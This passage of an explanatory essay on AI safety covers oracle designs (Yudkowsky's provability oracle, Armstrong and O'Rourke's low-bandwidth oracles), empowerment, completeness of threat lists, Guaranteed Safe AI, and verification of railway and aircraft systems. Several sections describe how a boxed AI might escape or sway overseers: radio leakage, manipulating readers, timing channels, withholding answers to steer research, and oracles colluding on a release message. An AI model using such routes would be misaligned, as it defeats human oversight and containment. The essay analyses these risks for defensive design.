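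Whether an environment counts as open-ended also depends on the definition. Zhu and Van Roy's insatiable linear bandit is open-ended by their definition, although it has none of the three recurring features. Its list of items is fixed from the start, the agent's actions don't change the items, and only an item's value matters.

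## Limiting an agent to a few possible outputs

Openness to a larger environment helped some of these systems keep producing novelty. A designer who wants a narrow domain could try the reverse and isolate an agent so that it can only give one of a few answers. In AI safety, an *oracle* is a system that can only answer questions.

### From an answering machine to a single bit

Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* works through this idea as a dialogue. Alice proposes an oracle, and Bob objects to each version until she has almost nothing left to remove. The later exchanges are rough notes, but the steps are clear.

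| Alice's restriction | Bob's objection |
|---|---|
| The AI only answers questions | If its makers get its goals wrong, it may want to do something else |
| It sits in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with one radio link for its answers | The currents in its transistors also give off radio waves |
| It runs inside three layers of simulation and knows nothing about its hardware | It can still manipulate the people who read its answers |
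| Its makers tell it nothing about people | It may deduce a great deal from its own code |
| Each answer is only a few bits long | The time at which an answer arrives can carry information too |
| Its makers control the timing and ask which of two policies is better | Nobody can trust the choice of an AI with the wrong goals |
| It sends proofs of theorems chosen in advance to a checker, which outputs 0 or 1 and is then burned with thermite | This might actually work, but it is now useless |

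Bob accepts the question about a theorem but not the one about policies, even though each produces a single bit. He accepts the theorem because people can check a proof without knowing anything about its author. Nobody can check whether the AI named the better policy, and Bob thinks it might coordinate with future AIs and name whichever policy leads towards a hostile AI.

### What a correct checker guarantees

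Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF) is a system of axioms from which mathematicians can derive most of mathematics. A formal proof in ZF is a sequence of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. One rule allows the line "B" after the lines "A" and "if A, then B". The checker tests the lines in order. It outputs 1 if every line passes and the last line is the chosen theorem, and 0 otherwise.

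If a statement has no proof, no sequence of lines will get a 1 for it. A 1 therefore means that the statement has a proof, even if a hostile AI wrote the lines. The AI's goals can only affect whether it hands over a proof. A 0 may mean that no proof exists, that the AI failed to find one, or that it withheld one. Yudkowsky, in *Safe but useless*, accepts that an untrusted superintelligence could stay silent for strategic reasons, but thinks people could very likely trust a positive answer. They can also ask for a proof of the statement's negation, which would settle the question the other way. If both requests get a 0, the question stays open.

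The guarantee depends on the axioms, the wording of the theorem and the checker. If the axioms contradicted one another, every statement would have a proof. If people wrote the theorem down wrongly, a 1 would mean that the AI had proved a different statement from the one they intended. The checker processes whatever the AI sends, so a flaw like the one in Dullien's faster server might let the AI control the bit. But a proof checker can be a short program that people can examine line by line without understanding the AI.

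Other assumptions concern the hardware, which the proof doesn't describe. The checker's computer must do what its program specifies, the AI must have no physical influence on the outside except through the checker, and nobody may see the proof itself. The bit must also be released at a fixed time. If it could arrive in any second of an hour, the AI could choose among 3,600 moments and send nearly 12 bits of information on top of the answer. Thompson's evolved circuit relied on influences that its wiring diagram left out, so the case that the hardware behaves as assumed has to come from physics and engineering. Yudkowsky nevertheless uses a system like this one as the threshold for his one-in-three claim about superintelligences.

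### A short menu and many questions

A short list of answers gets long quickly when people ask more than one question. Suppose an oracle has eight permitted answers and people ask it ten questions. A *transcript* is the full record of its answers, and there are

8¹⁰ = 1,073,741,824

possible transcripts. Somebody who read one every second would need 34 years to get through them. If the oracle can also stay silent, each question has nine possible results, and the total rises to 3,486,784,401. With eight answers and a hundred questions there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ transcripts.

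These totals limit how many different effects the oracle could choose between, provided its answers are its only influence. They don't show that any of the effects is harmful. An oracle that picks a canteen's lunch from eight ordinary dishes can produce about a billion different menus over ten working days, and none should cause alarm, because each dish is harmless whatever was served before it. An oracle that prescribes from a list of eight safe medicines needs a different argument, because two medicines may each be safe alone but dangerous together.

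It also matters when people choose their questions. If they write all ten in advance, they can review the ten before switching the oracle on. If each question depends on the answers so far, there is one possible opening question, eight possible second questions, 64 possible third questions, and so on. The total is

1 + 8 + 8² + … + 8⁹ = 153,391,689.

As long as people choose the next question by a fixed rule, there are no more transcripts than before. But every answer now also influences what they ask next.

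The provability oracle has this problem to a lesser degree. Suppose people submit ten theorems, and the AI can find proofs for six of them. It can withhold any combination of these proofs, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible transcripts, and every 1 in them is true. If people fixed the list in advance, withholding a proof deprives them of information but can't change the remaining questions. But if they abandon a line of research whenever they get a 0, an AI could influence the direction of their research without making a false report.

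Fixing the questions in advance can require many more of them. A mathematician may want to ask about a particular lemma only if an earlier one turned out to be provable. With two possible results at each of ten stages, covering every branch in advance would take 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 questions instead of ten.

### Answers from an approved list

Many useful questions have answers with no formal proof. For these, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which picks its answer from a list L that people have drawn up. As a worst case, they assume that the AI is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one message it could send would eventually get it released, and that release would give it the highest possible reward. An oracle free to send any message would therefore send one that gets it released. Restricting the oracle to L prevents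 this, because people have made sure that no answer on L could lead to its release.

The argument depends mostly on the condition that no allowed message would get the oracle released. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones, but they don't explain how to make the estimate. At the extreme, the oracle can only answer yes or no, and they consider it highly unlikely that either word would free it. This is plausible, but unlike the checker's guarantee, it relies on a judgement about how people would react. The condition also doesn't cover harms other than release, so a wrong "yes" to a surgeon's question could kill a patient even if the oracle stayed in its box.

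To encourage correct answers, people reward the oracle after seeing what happens. In one example, L is a list of companies and the question is whose shares will do best next week. If the chosen company comes in at rank r, the reward is

R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies. With five companies, the oracle gets 1 for naming the best performer, 0.75 for the next best and 0 for the worst.

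But investors may react to the answer. Suppose the best share would have risen by 6% and the runner-up by 5%, and being named adds half a percentage point. The runner-up would still lose if the oracle named it, so the right answer stays the same. Armstrong and O'Rourke call such a question *top answer preserving*. If being named adds two points instead, the runner-up would rise by 7% and win if the oracle named it. The oracle could then earn the full reward by naming either company, and would be deciding the result instead of predicting it. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against questions of this second kind.

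Armstrong and O'Rourke also recognise that a safe list may not stay safe over several answers. They require the reward to be *episodic*, meaning that the oracle tries to maximise only the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are each harmless but together lead to its release. Using a different oracle for each answer does not always solve this. Suppose people trust any message of up to five bits, but need ten bits to answer a question with 1,024 possible answers. If two oracles supply five bits each and neither gets a reward until people have read both halves, they could cooperate on a dangerous ten-bit message.

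The two halves cause no such trouble if people can check the first before asking for the second. Suppose a computer centre with 32 racks of 32 components has a faulty component. One oracle names a rack, and engineers test the whole rack for a fault. They reward that oracle and shut it down before asking another which component to replace. There are still 1,024 possible transcripts, but neither oracle can gain by cooperating. The safety of repeated use therefore now depends on the oracles having the reward their designers intended. The provability oracle's positive answers don't depend on that assumption.

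The same paper's *counterfactual oracle* relies on incentives alone rather than a limited list of outputs, and it can send messages of any length. It earns a reward only on the rare occasions when a machine scores its answer and nobody ever reads it, so it gains nothing by influencing readers.

### Empowerment

A designer might still want to measure how much influence a set of outputs provides. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), proposed a measure for animals and robots. An agent's *empowerment* is the greatest amount of information that its actions could carry into its later sensor readings:

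𝔈 = max I(A; S), over all probability distributions for A.

Here A is a sequence of n actions, S is what the agent senses afterwards, and I(A; S) is the mutual information between them. The maximum of I(A; S) over distributions of A is called the *channel capacity*. It describes what the agent could do, regardless of what it tends to do. Empowerment is measured in bits if the logarithms are to base 2, and it is zero if the agent has no control over what it senses.

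Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment* that if every action has one definite result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. An agent with eight buttons that light eight different lamps has 3 bits of empowerment. If two of the buttons light the same lamp, the agent can produce only seven results, and its empowerment falls to log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits.

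Letting an agent take more actions in a row can add few new outcomes. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) gives the example of an agent on a grid that can step north, south, east or west or stay put. Five moves allow 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences, but on an open grid these end on only 61 different squares. The agent's empowerment is therefore log₂ 61, or about 5.9 bits, although specifying one of the sequences would take 11.6 bits. According to the paper, empowerment in such a world grows only logarithmically with the number of moves, but jumps when the agent comes within reach of an object it can manipulate.

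An oracle that answers ten questions, each with one of eight possible answers, has an empowerment of at most log₂ 8¹⁰ = 30 bits. Its empowerment may be far lower, and it is zero if everyone ignores the answers. This limit holds even if the oracle sees the results of earlier answers before giving later ones. Salge and colleagues distinguish *open-loop* empowerment, where the agent chooses all its actions in advance, from *closed-loop* empowerment, where it can respond to feedback. They cite an example in which feedback raised empowerment. An overseer should therefore use the closed-loop version when an oracle can see how people respond.

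The original measure also falls short for this purpose because it counts only changes that the agent can sense. If people switch an oracle off as soon as it answers, it senses nothing more, but its answer may still change a great deal. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) instead defines empowerment in terms of future states of the world, which suits an overseer better.

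Empowerment measures how many futures an agent can bring about, without ranking them. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes it as a measure of possibility, not of actual reward. An agent that controls thirty coloured lamps has 30 bits of empowerment, while an agent that can only choose between war and peace has one. Low empowerment means that an agent has few outcomes to choose from, but people must still examine what those outcomes are.

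### The cost in usefulness

Bob's last objection is that Alice has made the AI safe by giving up everything people wanted it for. Yudkowsky's ideal model of a safe but useless agent is a rock. He also compares the problem to scissors, which can hurt someone if they can cut paper. Wrapping the blades in foam rubber makes them safe, but then they cut only clay, so anyone who recommends the wrapped scissors should name something valuable that people can do by cutting clay.

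Alice suggests asking whether ZF can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. Bob grants that the oracle could put some fields of mathematics decades ahead. But he thinks it would have saved his own field, the mathematics of AI alignment, only a week or a month, because most of the work there is thinking of theorems worth proving. Alice then proposes letting the AI suggest the theorems. This would make it more useful, but Bob points out that it would also give the AI a rich output channel again, with many ways to influence the design of future AI systems.

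Yudkowsky sets a very high standard for usefulness. Bob wants to know how the oracle would save the world, and advancing mathematics by decades doesn't count. Yudkowsky also claims only that nobody knows of a use that meets this standard, which is weaker than proving that none exists.

Comments on Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* suggest a broader use. One describes the oracle as equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a good SAT solver, a program that looks for values of true-or-false variables that meet a set of conditions. Many practical tasks fit this form, including timetabling and circuit design. They belong to NP, a large class of problems whose solutions may be hard to find but are quick to check. AI systems already write machine-checked proofs, so the general arrangement is plausible.

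People can even get a whole solution from yes-or-no answers. The comments suggest asking whether there is a solution that starts with 1, or with 0, and then repeating the question for each later bit. People could recover a 1,000-bit timetable this way in at most 2,000 questions, assuming the AI always does its best to answer. If it can stay silent and several timetables meet the conditions, it can influence which one people get.

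People can remove the AI's choice among solutions by asking for the alphabetically first one. Only one solution comes first, so the AI can give the right answer or none. But the AI must now also prove that no earlier solution exists, and that proof may be far too long to write down.

A checker can sometimes avoid this by questioning the AI instead of reading a finished proof. Suppose a colour-blind person wants to know whether two balls differ in colour. They hide the balls, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, then show them to a friend and ask whether the balls had been swapped. If the balls are identical, the friend can only guess, and has about one chance in a million of being right twenty times in a row. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that exchanges like this can verify answers to a class of problems believed to be much larger than NP. The checker could run the exchange inside the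 sealed system and release only its verdict.

As with other formal verification, the guarantee covers only the conditions that people wrote down. A timetable that keeps every pair of trains apart may still strand passengers overnight. Nobody knows how to write such conditions for Alice's earlier question about which of two policies is better.

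## When a list of threats is complete

A checker that never considers stranded passengers is a small example of the problem that Ladkin (2005), in *Ontological Analysis*, calls the completeness question: have you thought of everything and, if so, how do you know? A proof can show that a design meets its written requirements, but it usually can't show that those requirements are adequate.

### Complete relative to a model

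Suppose a clinic keeps vaccines in a fridge overnight. If the fridge gets too warm, an alarm phones a nurse, who can move the vaccines in time. Engineers use a *fault tree* to show which combinations of failures lead to an unwanted event:

```
The vaccines spoil
└─ AND
   ├─ A: the alarm fails to bring help
   └─ OR: cooling stops
      ├─ C: the compressor breaks
      └─ AND
         ├─ M: the mains power fails
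         └─ G: the backup generator fails to start
```

A *cut set* is a combination of failures that is enough to cause the top event. It is *minimal* if removing any one failure would make it insufficient. This tree has two minimal cut sets, {A, C} and {A, M, G}. Each of the four failures either happens or doesn't, which makes 16 combinations. Five of them spoil the vaccines, and each of those contains at least one minimal cut set.

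A threat list has *relative completeness* if, within a stated model and under stated assumptions, every path to the harm passes through an item on the list. In a fault tree, this means every minimal cut set contains a listed failure. The lists {A} and {C, G} are therefore both complete for the fridge. If the clinic could prevent every failure on either list, it would block every path in the tree.

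Such a list can go wrong in two ways. One is to omit a path that the model contains, as when an analyst lists only C and overlooks the path through a power cut. A colleague or a computer can find this mistake by checking the cut sets.

The other kind of mistake is to leave a path out of the model. Many vaccines also spoil if they freeze. If the thermostat sticks and the fridge gets too cold, an alarm that reacts only to warmth won't sound, even if it is working perfectly. The list {A} is still complete relative to the tree, but it offers no protection against freezing. Checking the tree again won't reveal the mistake, because freezing isn't in it.

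Ladkin (2016), in *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, finds it odd that people call completeness impossible, since any decent method of hazard analysis includes some test of relative completeness. In the same discussion, the safety researcher Drew Rae agrees that whether an analysis is complete within a model has a definite answer in theory, but only if engineers can build a complete causal model and keep it accurate. If the clinic buys a second fridge without an alarm, its tree is no longer accurate, even though it was correct when drawn.

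### Harms, routes and necessary steps

People use "threat list" for lists of quite different things:

- A list of *harms* names bad results, such as spoilt vaccines or an injured nurse.
- A list of *routes* names the sequences of steps that lead to a harm, such as a broken compressor followed by a silent alarm.
- A list of *necessary steps* names steps that every route to a harm must include, such as the failure of the alarm in the fault tree.

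A list of the steps necessary to reach a goal can be complete even when nobody can list every route to it. For example, a group that wants to build a nuclear weapon might bribe a guard, set up a front company or do something that nobody has thought of. But every known type of nuclear weapon needs fissile material, such as highly enriched uranium or plutonium, to sustain a chain reaction. Inspectors who track all such material can therefore block even routes they haven't thought of.

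This claim rests mostly on nuclear physics. Physicists have measured which nuclei can sustain a chain reaction, and chemical explosives release millions of times less energy per kilogram than fission does. Fusion weapons get much of their energy from hydrogen, but existing designs use a fission explosion to ignite it. The claim that they need fission rests on engineering experience, because no known law of physics rules out a fusion weapon that works without it.

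The claim also depends on how people describe the harm. A group must obtain fissile material to build a nuclear weapon, but not to cause a nuclear explosion, since it might trick a government into launching one of its own weapons. It also does not need fissile material to scatter radioactive waste with an ordinary bomb.

Identifying a necessary step helps defenders only if they can block it without losing too much else. Every harmful act by a computer requires electricity, so "uses electricity" is a complete list of one item, but blocking it would also stop everything useful that computers do. Fissile material is a better item to guard because it is rare, hard to make and has few other uses.

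### What hazard reviews miss

Engineers at the chemical company ICI developed one of the best-known reviews, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in 1963. A team reviewing a design combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow. For each pipe, the team asks what could cause no flow, too much flow or reverse flow, and what would happen next. The guide words help the team cover all the deviations, but people can still miss a cause or a consequence. Ladkin therefore argues that HAZOP cannot answer the completeness question.

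He says the same of *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), in which a team lists the ways each part or step of a process could fail, then scores them for likelihood and severity. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* compares hospital teams' lists for two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin, with incidents that staff reported over three years. Of the 22 incidents that qualified for the comparison, 13 (59%) were of types the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven involved missed doses and two involved drug charts that gave the wrong route for the medicine. Hospital staff could easily have understood all nine. The teams' likelihood scores also had little relation to how often staff reported each failure.

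With so few incidents, the long-run share could plausibly lie between about 39% and 77%. The comparison also leaves out failures that nobody reported or that had not happened yet.

Another approach is to compare separate reviews. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared the results of two techniques used at a clinic for patients taking anti-clotting drugs with each other and with risks identified retrospectively.

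The overlap between two reviews can give a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, another finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all hazards, there are about 100. The two lists together contain 70, so about 30 are missing. This estimate assumes that the first team's hazards were no easier for the second team to find than the rest. In practice, both teams will probably notice the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones, so the true number missing is likely to be higher.

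Nuclear engineers use fault trees and similar models to estimate how often accidents will happen, a method called *probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA). *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), uses *completeness uncertainty* to mean uncertainty about risks missing from the model.

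Analysts know about some of these gaps. A plant's model may leave out earthquakes, for instance, or accidents while the reactor is shut down. Analysts can then either extend the model or use a deliberately pessimistic calculation to show that the missing part adds little risk. According to the NRC guidance, this works only for known gaps. For unknown ones, engineers rely on other methods, such as safety margins. A wall built thicker than the calculations require may help in an accident that the model left out.

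Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, propose adding a branch for "unknown causes" to the fault tree. If P_K is the probability of failure from known causes and P_T the probability of failure from any cause, the probability from unknown causes is

P_U = (P_T − P_K)/(1 − P_K),

assuming that the known and unknown causes are independent. They report that the failure rates of launch rockets have historically levelled off at around 1 in 200. Suppose a fault tree for a new rocket gives a failure rate of only 1 in 1,000, but engineers expect it to do no better than earlier rockets. Then P_U is about 0.004, so roughly four-fifths of the risk comes from causes missing from the tree. This is not far-fetched. Early risk assessments of the Space Shuttle identified only a small fraction of the risk that later became apparent.

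This method gets P_T from experience with similar systems. Everett and Dezfuli argue that someone without any belief about P_T would have no reason to suspect unknown causes. That seems too strong, since a person can suspect that a list is incomplete without being able to estimate how much is missing. An engineer assessing a new kind of AI agent may be in this position.

### Estimating how much is unseen

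Past incidents can sometimes provide an estimate without a fault tree. Suppose a warehouse has recorded 200 losses of stock and sorted them by type, and 12 of the types have occurred exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate*, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is that the next loss has a probability of

12/200 = 6%

of being a type not yet on record.

To see why, we can set aside each of the 200 losses in turn and check whether its type appears among the other 199. The type will be missing exactly when it occurs only once in the full record, which is true of 12 of the 200 losses.

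The estimate is rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Suresh, 2017) shows that its worst-case mean squared error is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n for n observations. With 200 observations, the worst-case root-mean-square error is about 5.6 percentage points, nearly as large as the estimate itself. No method can guarantee an error below about 3.5 points by this measure.

An estimate of zero does not prove the list is complete, either. Even if unseen types made up 1% of all losses, there would be a 13% chance that none appeared among the first 200. The estimate also measures only how often new types will occur, not how much damage they will do, so a rare new type could be a fire that destroys the warehouse.

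The calculation assumes that every loss is an independent draw from the same unchanging source. This may be reasonable for leaks and dropped crates. If the owner prevents every recorded type of accident, there will be about 12 losses instead of 200.

But suppose the losses are thefts. When the owner blocks the recorded methods, thieves can look for others, and there may still be 200 thefts, all by new methods. The 6% figure was measured while the old methods worked. It becomes less reliable as thieves get better at finding alternatives, so it is a poor guide to what an agent will do if it searches for the nearest unblocked strategy.

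### Guaranteed safe AI

Dangerous AI systems should come with a quantitative guarantee of safety relative to an explicit model, according to Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that testing alone cannot provide this. As an example, they mention that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Their proposal has three components:

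- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

The world model must cover all future effects relevant to the specification, but it does not have to predict them exactly. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* explains that it can be a *sound overapproximation*, which allows for everything that could happen and perhaps some things that could not.

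Suppose an AI system controls the heating in a room that must stay below 50°C for eight hours. The room starts at 20°C, and the heater, the sun and the people inside can together warm it by at most 3 degrees an hour. According to this model, the system is safe because the room cannot get hotter than 44°C in that time. Nobody has to predict what the people will do, because the limit of 3 degrees an hour already includes the most heat the model assumes they can add. But the guarantee no longer holds if someone lights a stove that isn't in the model.

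Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, objects that any such proof applies only to a simplified representation of the world. For example, engineers verified the Perseverance Mars lander's software, but this did not guarantee that its transistors would work or that it would land safely.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. But someone has to supply ε, and a model that leaves out stoves contains no information about how often people light one. A capable agent might also seek out situations where the model is wrong, so an error rate measured in ordinary use could be far too low.

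They also argue that an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably only if the world is predictable enough to model. This argument, like the one from chaos, does not apply to short strategies that need little prediction. The AI system might also have an accurate model that people could not understand or check.

Their most persuasive reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so other people can check them for mistakes. Engineers can also use a *runtime monitor*, which compares what happens with what the model allows and switches to a simpler backup system if the two don't match. If the model allows at most 23°C after an hour and the room reaches 25°C, the monitor can detect that something is wrong five hours before the room would reach 50°C at that rate.

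Monitoring can be useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee is conditional and a monitor can check whether its conditions still hold. One commenter overlooks this in saying that monitoring, though an excellent idea, would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. However, a monitor needs a warning sign that appears before the harm, and a persuasive message may not provide one.

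Another comment asks how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. If the set includes everything people might conceivably do after reading a message, hardly any system that talks to people will pass. If the set is smaller, somebody has to show that no message could persuade a person to act outside it. Nobody knows how to do this, so the approach looks much more promising for a heater than for a chatbot.

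*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that engineers can today verify only systems simpler than those the proposal is meant to cover, and that verifying them takes a lot of work. Its author hopes that AI tools will make verification much faster.

### Named risks and a duty to look for others

Policies for advanced AI models generally do not rely on a proof that their lists are complete. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* belongs to a voluntary code that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must assess four named risks from their most advanced models:

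- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

Companies must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. These five types cover almost every large harm, because almost any large harm affects society as a whole, but such a broad list gives a tester little idea of what to test. The code therefore also requires companies to consider past incidents and near misses, and to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. After release, companies must keep monitoring their models and generally give independent evaluators access to them.

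For each risk the code names, a company must define measurable levels of risk based on what the model can do, but for other risks it may use different criteria if such levels are unsuitable. The code also requires a safety margin to allow for problems such as tests that underestimate a model's abilities. But a margin on a cyberattack test does not protect against a danger that nobody is testing for. The European Commission text mentions quantitative safety guarantees as a possible safeguard but does not require them.

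AI developers have used similar combinations in their policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It put other concerns, such as models that deliberately do badly on tests, into categories for further research. A danger outside both groups would have no threshold until somebody noticed it and added it.

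When Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, it described a method closer to a list of necessary steps. Its researchers would study the paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then identify the minimum capabilities a model would need to play a part in them. This could cover many variations on a path without listing each one. But a capability needed for every path they studied may not be needed for one they missed. To rule that out, they would need a reason as general as the physics that makes fissile material necessary for a nuclear weapon.

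## Railways, aircraft and cars

Transport engineers have long tried to make a machine's surroundings simple enough to reason about. They have come closest on railways, partly succeeded in the air, and had the most difficulty on public roads.

### Railway interlocking

An *interlocking* is a system that prevents conflicting train movements in a station. It controls the signals and the *points*, which are movable rails that send a train one way or another. It detects trains with *track circuits*, which pass a current through the rails of each section of the line. When a train's wheels short the circuit, the interlocking treats that section as occupied.

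When a signaller requests a *route* for a train, the interlocking

1. checks that no other route has reserved the same points or sections
2. moves the points and locks them
3. checks that the points have actually moved
4. turns the signal at the start of the route green.

Engineers write the detailed rules for each station by hand, so they can make mistakes. In *Verification of railway interlocking systems*, Busard, Cappart and colleagues (2015) turned the rules for the Belgian station of Namêche into a finite model. The station has 14 routes, 7 points and 7 track circuits. If each of these has only two values, such as "occupied" and "clear", there are 2²⁸ ≈ 268 million combinations. The model also includes locks and two moving trains.

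A *model checker* starts from the initial state, adds every state that one step can lead to, and repeats this until it finds no new ones. It can then check whether a property holds in all of them. Busard and colleagues wrote 132 properties that must hold in every state and 7 about how states follow one another. For example, no train may derail, the fronts of two trains may never be in the same section, and points may not move under a train. Checking the 132 took less than fifteen minutes. When the team deliberately left out one lock, the checker found a sequence of steps ending in a head-on collision.

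The proof covers every order in which the simulated signaller can request routes, so nobody has to list the good and bad orders. But it assumes that trains obey the signals, and the model leaves out speed, level crossings, neighbouring interlockings, broken rails and trespassers.

On 18 January 2026, a train derailed on a broken rail near Adamuz in Spain, and an oncoming train hit it, killing 46 people. *Adamuz accident investigators warn of risk of another tragedy* (Sáiz-Pardo, 2026) reports evidence that the rail had been broken for about 22 hours, while 47 trains passed over it. The voltage in the track circuit had dropped from 2.182 to 1.540 volts. According to *Spanish police report* (Saíz-Pardo and Balín, 2026), the system gave a warning only below 0.780 volts, so it treated the section as clear. A model that gives each track circuit only two values can't represent this drop, just as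 a diagram of logic gates left out what Thompson's transistors were doing.

The signalling responded to the derailment. The first train struck some points, which set the signal on the other track to stop, and the second train braked automatically from 216 km/h. But a train at that speed travels 60 metres a second, and the collision came only 15 seconds after the derailment, according to Sur in English's *Broken track caused Adamuz train crash, black boxes reveal* (2026).

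Diario de Navarra's *Adif sabía que había riesgo "catastrófico"* (2026) describes a written warning from 2024 that the system might not detect broken rails. Of the 44 breaks that the track operator, Adif, had recorded since 2017, monitoring systems detected only 18, workers found 17 and train drivers found nine. Leaving broken rails out of an interlocking model is reasonable only if some other safeguard deals with them.

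### A table of advice for pilots

Aircraft can be at any height and fly in any direction, so a finite model of an encounter has to be an approximation. ACAS X, a collision avoidance system developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration, advises pilots to change or maintain their vertical speed. It is meant to stop another aircraft, the intruder, from coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) studied a version with 16 advisories, such as "do not climb" and "climb at 1,500 feet a minute or more". This version could also announce that no action was needed, or tell a pilot facing several intruders to level off.

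The advice comes from a table. Its designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, with a large penalty for a near-collision and a small one for each advisory, so that the system would not interrupt pilots needlessly. They then chose sample values for each quantity:

| Quantity | Sample values |
|---|---|
| Height of the intruder relative to the aircraft | 45 |
| Vertical speed of the aircraft | 25 |
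| Vertical speed of the intruder | 25 |
| Previous advisory and the pilot's response | 33 |
| Horizontal distance | 101 |
| Relative horizontal speed | 187 |
| Angle of approach | 37 |

Multiplying these gives about 648.6 billion states. For each state, the table contains a score for every advisory, based on the average result over possible futures. In flight, ACAS X estimates scores for states that fall between those in the table and uses them, along with some further rules, to pick the best advisory.

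Jeannin and colleagues worked out where the intruder must be for a given advisory to prevent a near-collision. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, straight towards each other, closing at 1,000 feet a second. ACAS X tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. The model allows five seconds for the pilot to react, then requires an upward acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity. If the aircraft stays level for those five seconds, it needs about 5.6 more to gain 100 feet. By then they are 10,600 feet closer, so they must start at least 11,100 feet apart to keep the 500-foot margin.

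A pilot who climbs faster only ends up higher, so the slowest permitted climb bounds all the others. The team used a theorem prover to check that its conditions cover every flight path the model allows. The model assumes that the pilot follows the advice, that neither aircraft turns or changes its horizontal speed, and that the intruder's vertical speed stays constant.

Jeannin and colleagues then compared the table with these conditions at every sample state, which took a computer cluster about eight days. At roughly 15 billion states, or 2.3%, the table's advice failed the condition although another advisory would have passed. Many of these cases are acceptable if ACAS X can correct its advice a few seconds later. Allowing for such corrections reduced the number to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. Not all of these are dangerous, because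 the conditions are stricter than necessary. They call the comparison a test rather than a verification because it doesn't cover states between the samples.

### Replacing the table with neural networks

ACAS Xu is a version for unmanned aircraft that advises turns instead of climbs. Researchers compressed its table from two gigabytes to less than three megabytes by training 45 neural networks to imitate it. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network to use. Each network has five inputs: the intruder's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

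Engineers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice in an encounter they had not tested. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that either finds an input that violates a property or proves that there is none. Each network has 300 units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Once it is fixed which units are passing numbers on, a standard method can quickly check all the inputs that produce that pattern, but there are 2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. Reluplex therefore starts without fixing any units and considers a unit's two cases separately only when it has to. Doing this for about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

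Katz and colleagues checked ten properties:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores well enough | Held for 41 networks; ran out of time on 4 |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Held for 1 network; failed for 35 |
| 3 and 4. In certain encounters with the intruder straight ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | Each held for 42 networks |
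| 5, 6, 9 and 10. The advice is consistent in particular regions, such as a strong right turn if a nearby intruder approaches from the left | Each held for the one network tested |
| 7. With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | Ran out of time on the one network tested |
| 8. With a large vertical separation and a previous "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Failed for the one network tested |

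The team later judged the failures of property 2 acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The failure of property 8 was a real disagreement with the original table, and the team planned to retrain the network. The question remained open where time ran out.

These proofs are slightly weaker than they sound, because Reluplex rounds numbers as it calculates. They also cover only single pieces of advice, and an aircraft may receive several in a row. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to verify that following the advice prevents collisions.

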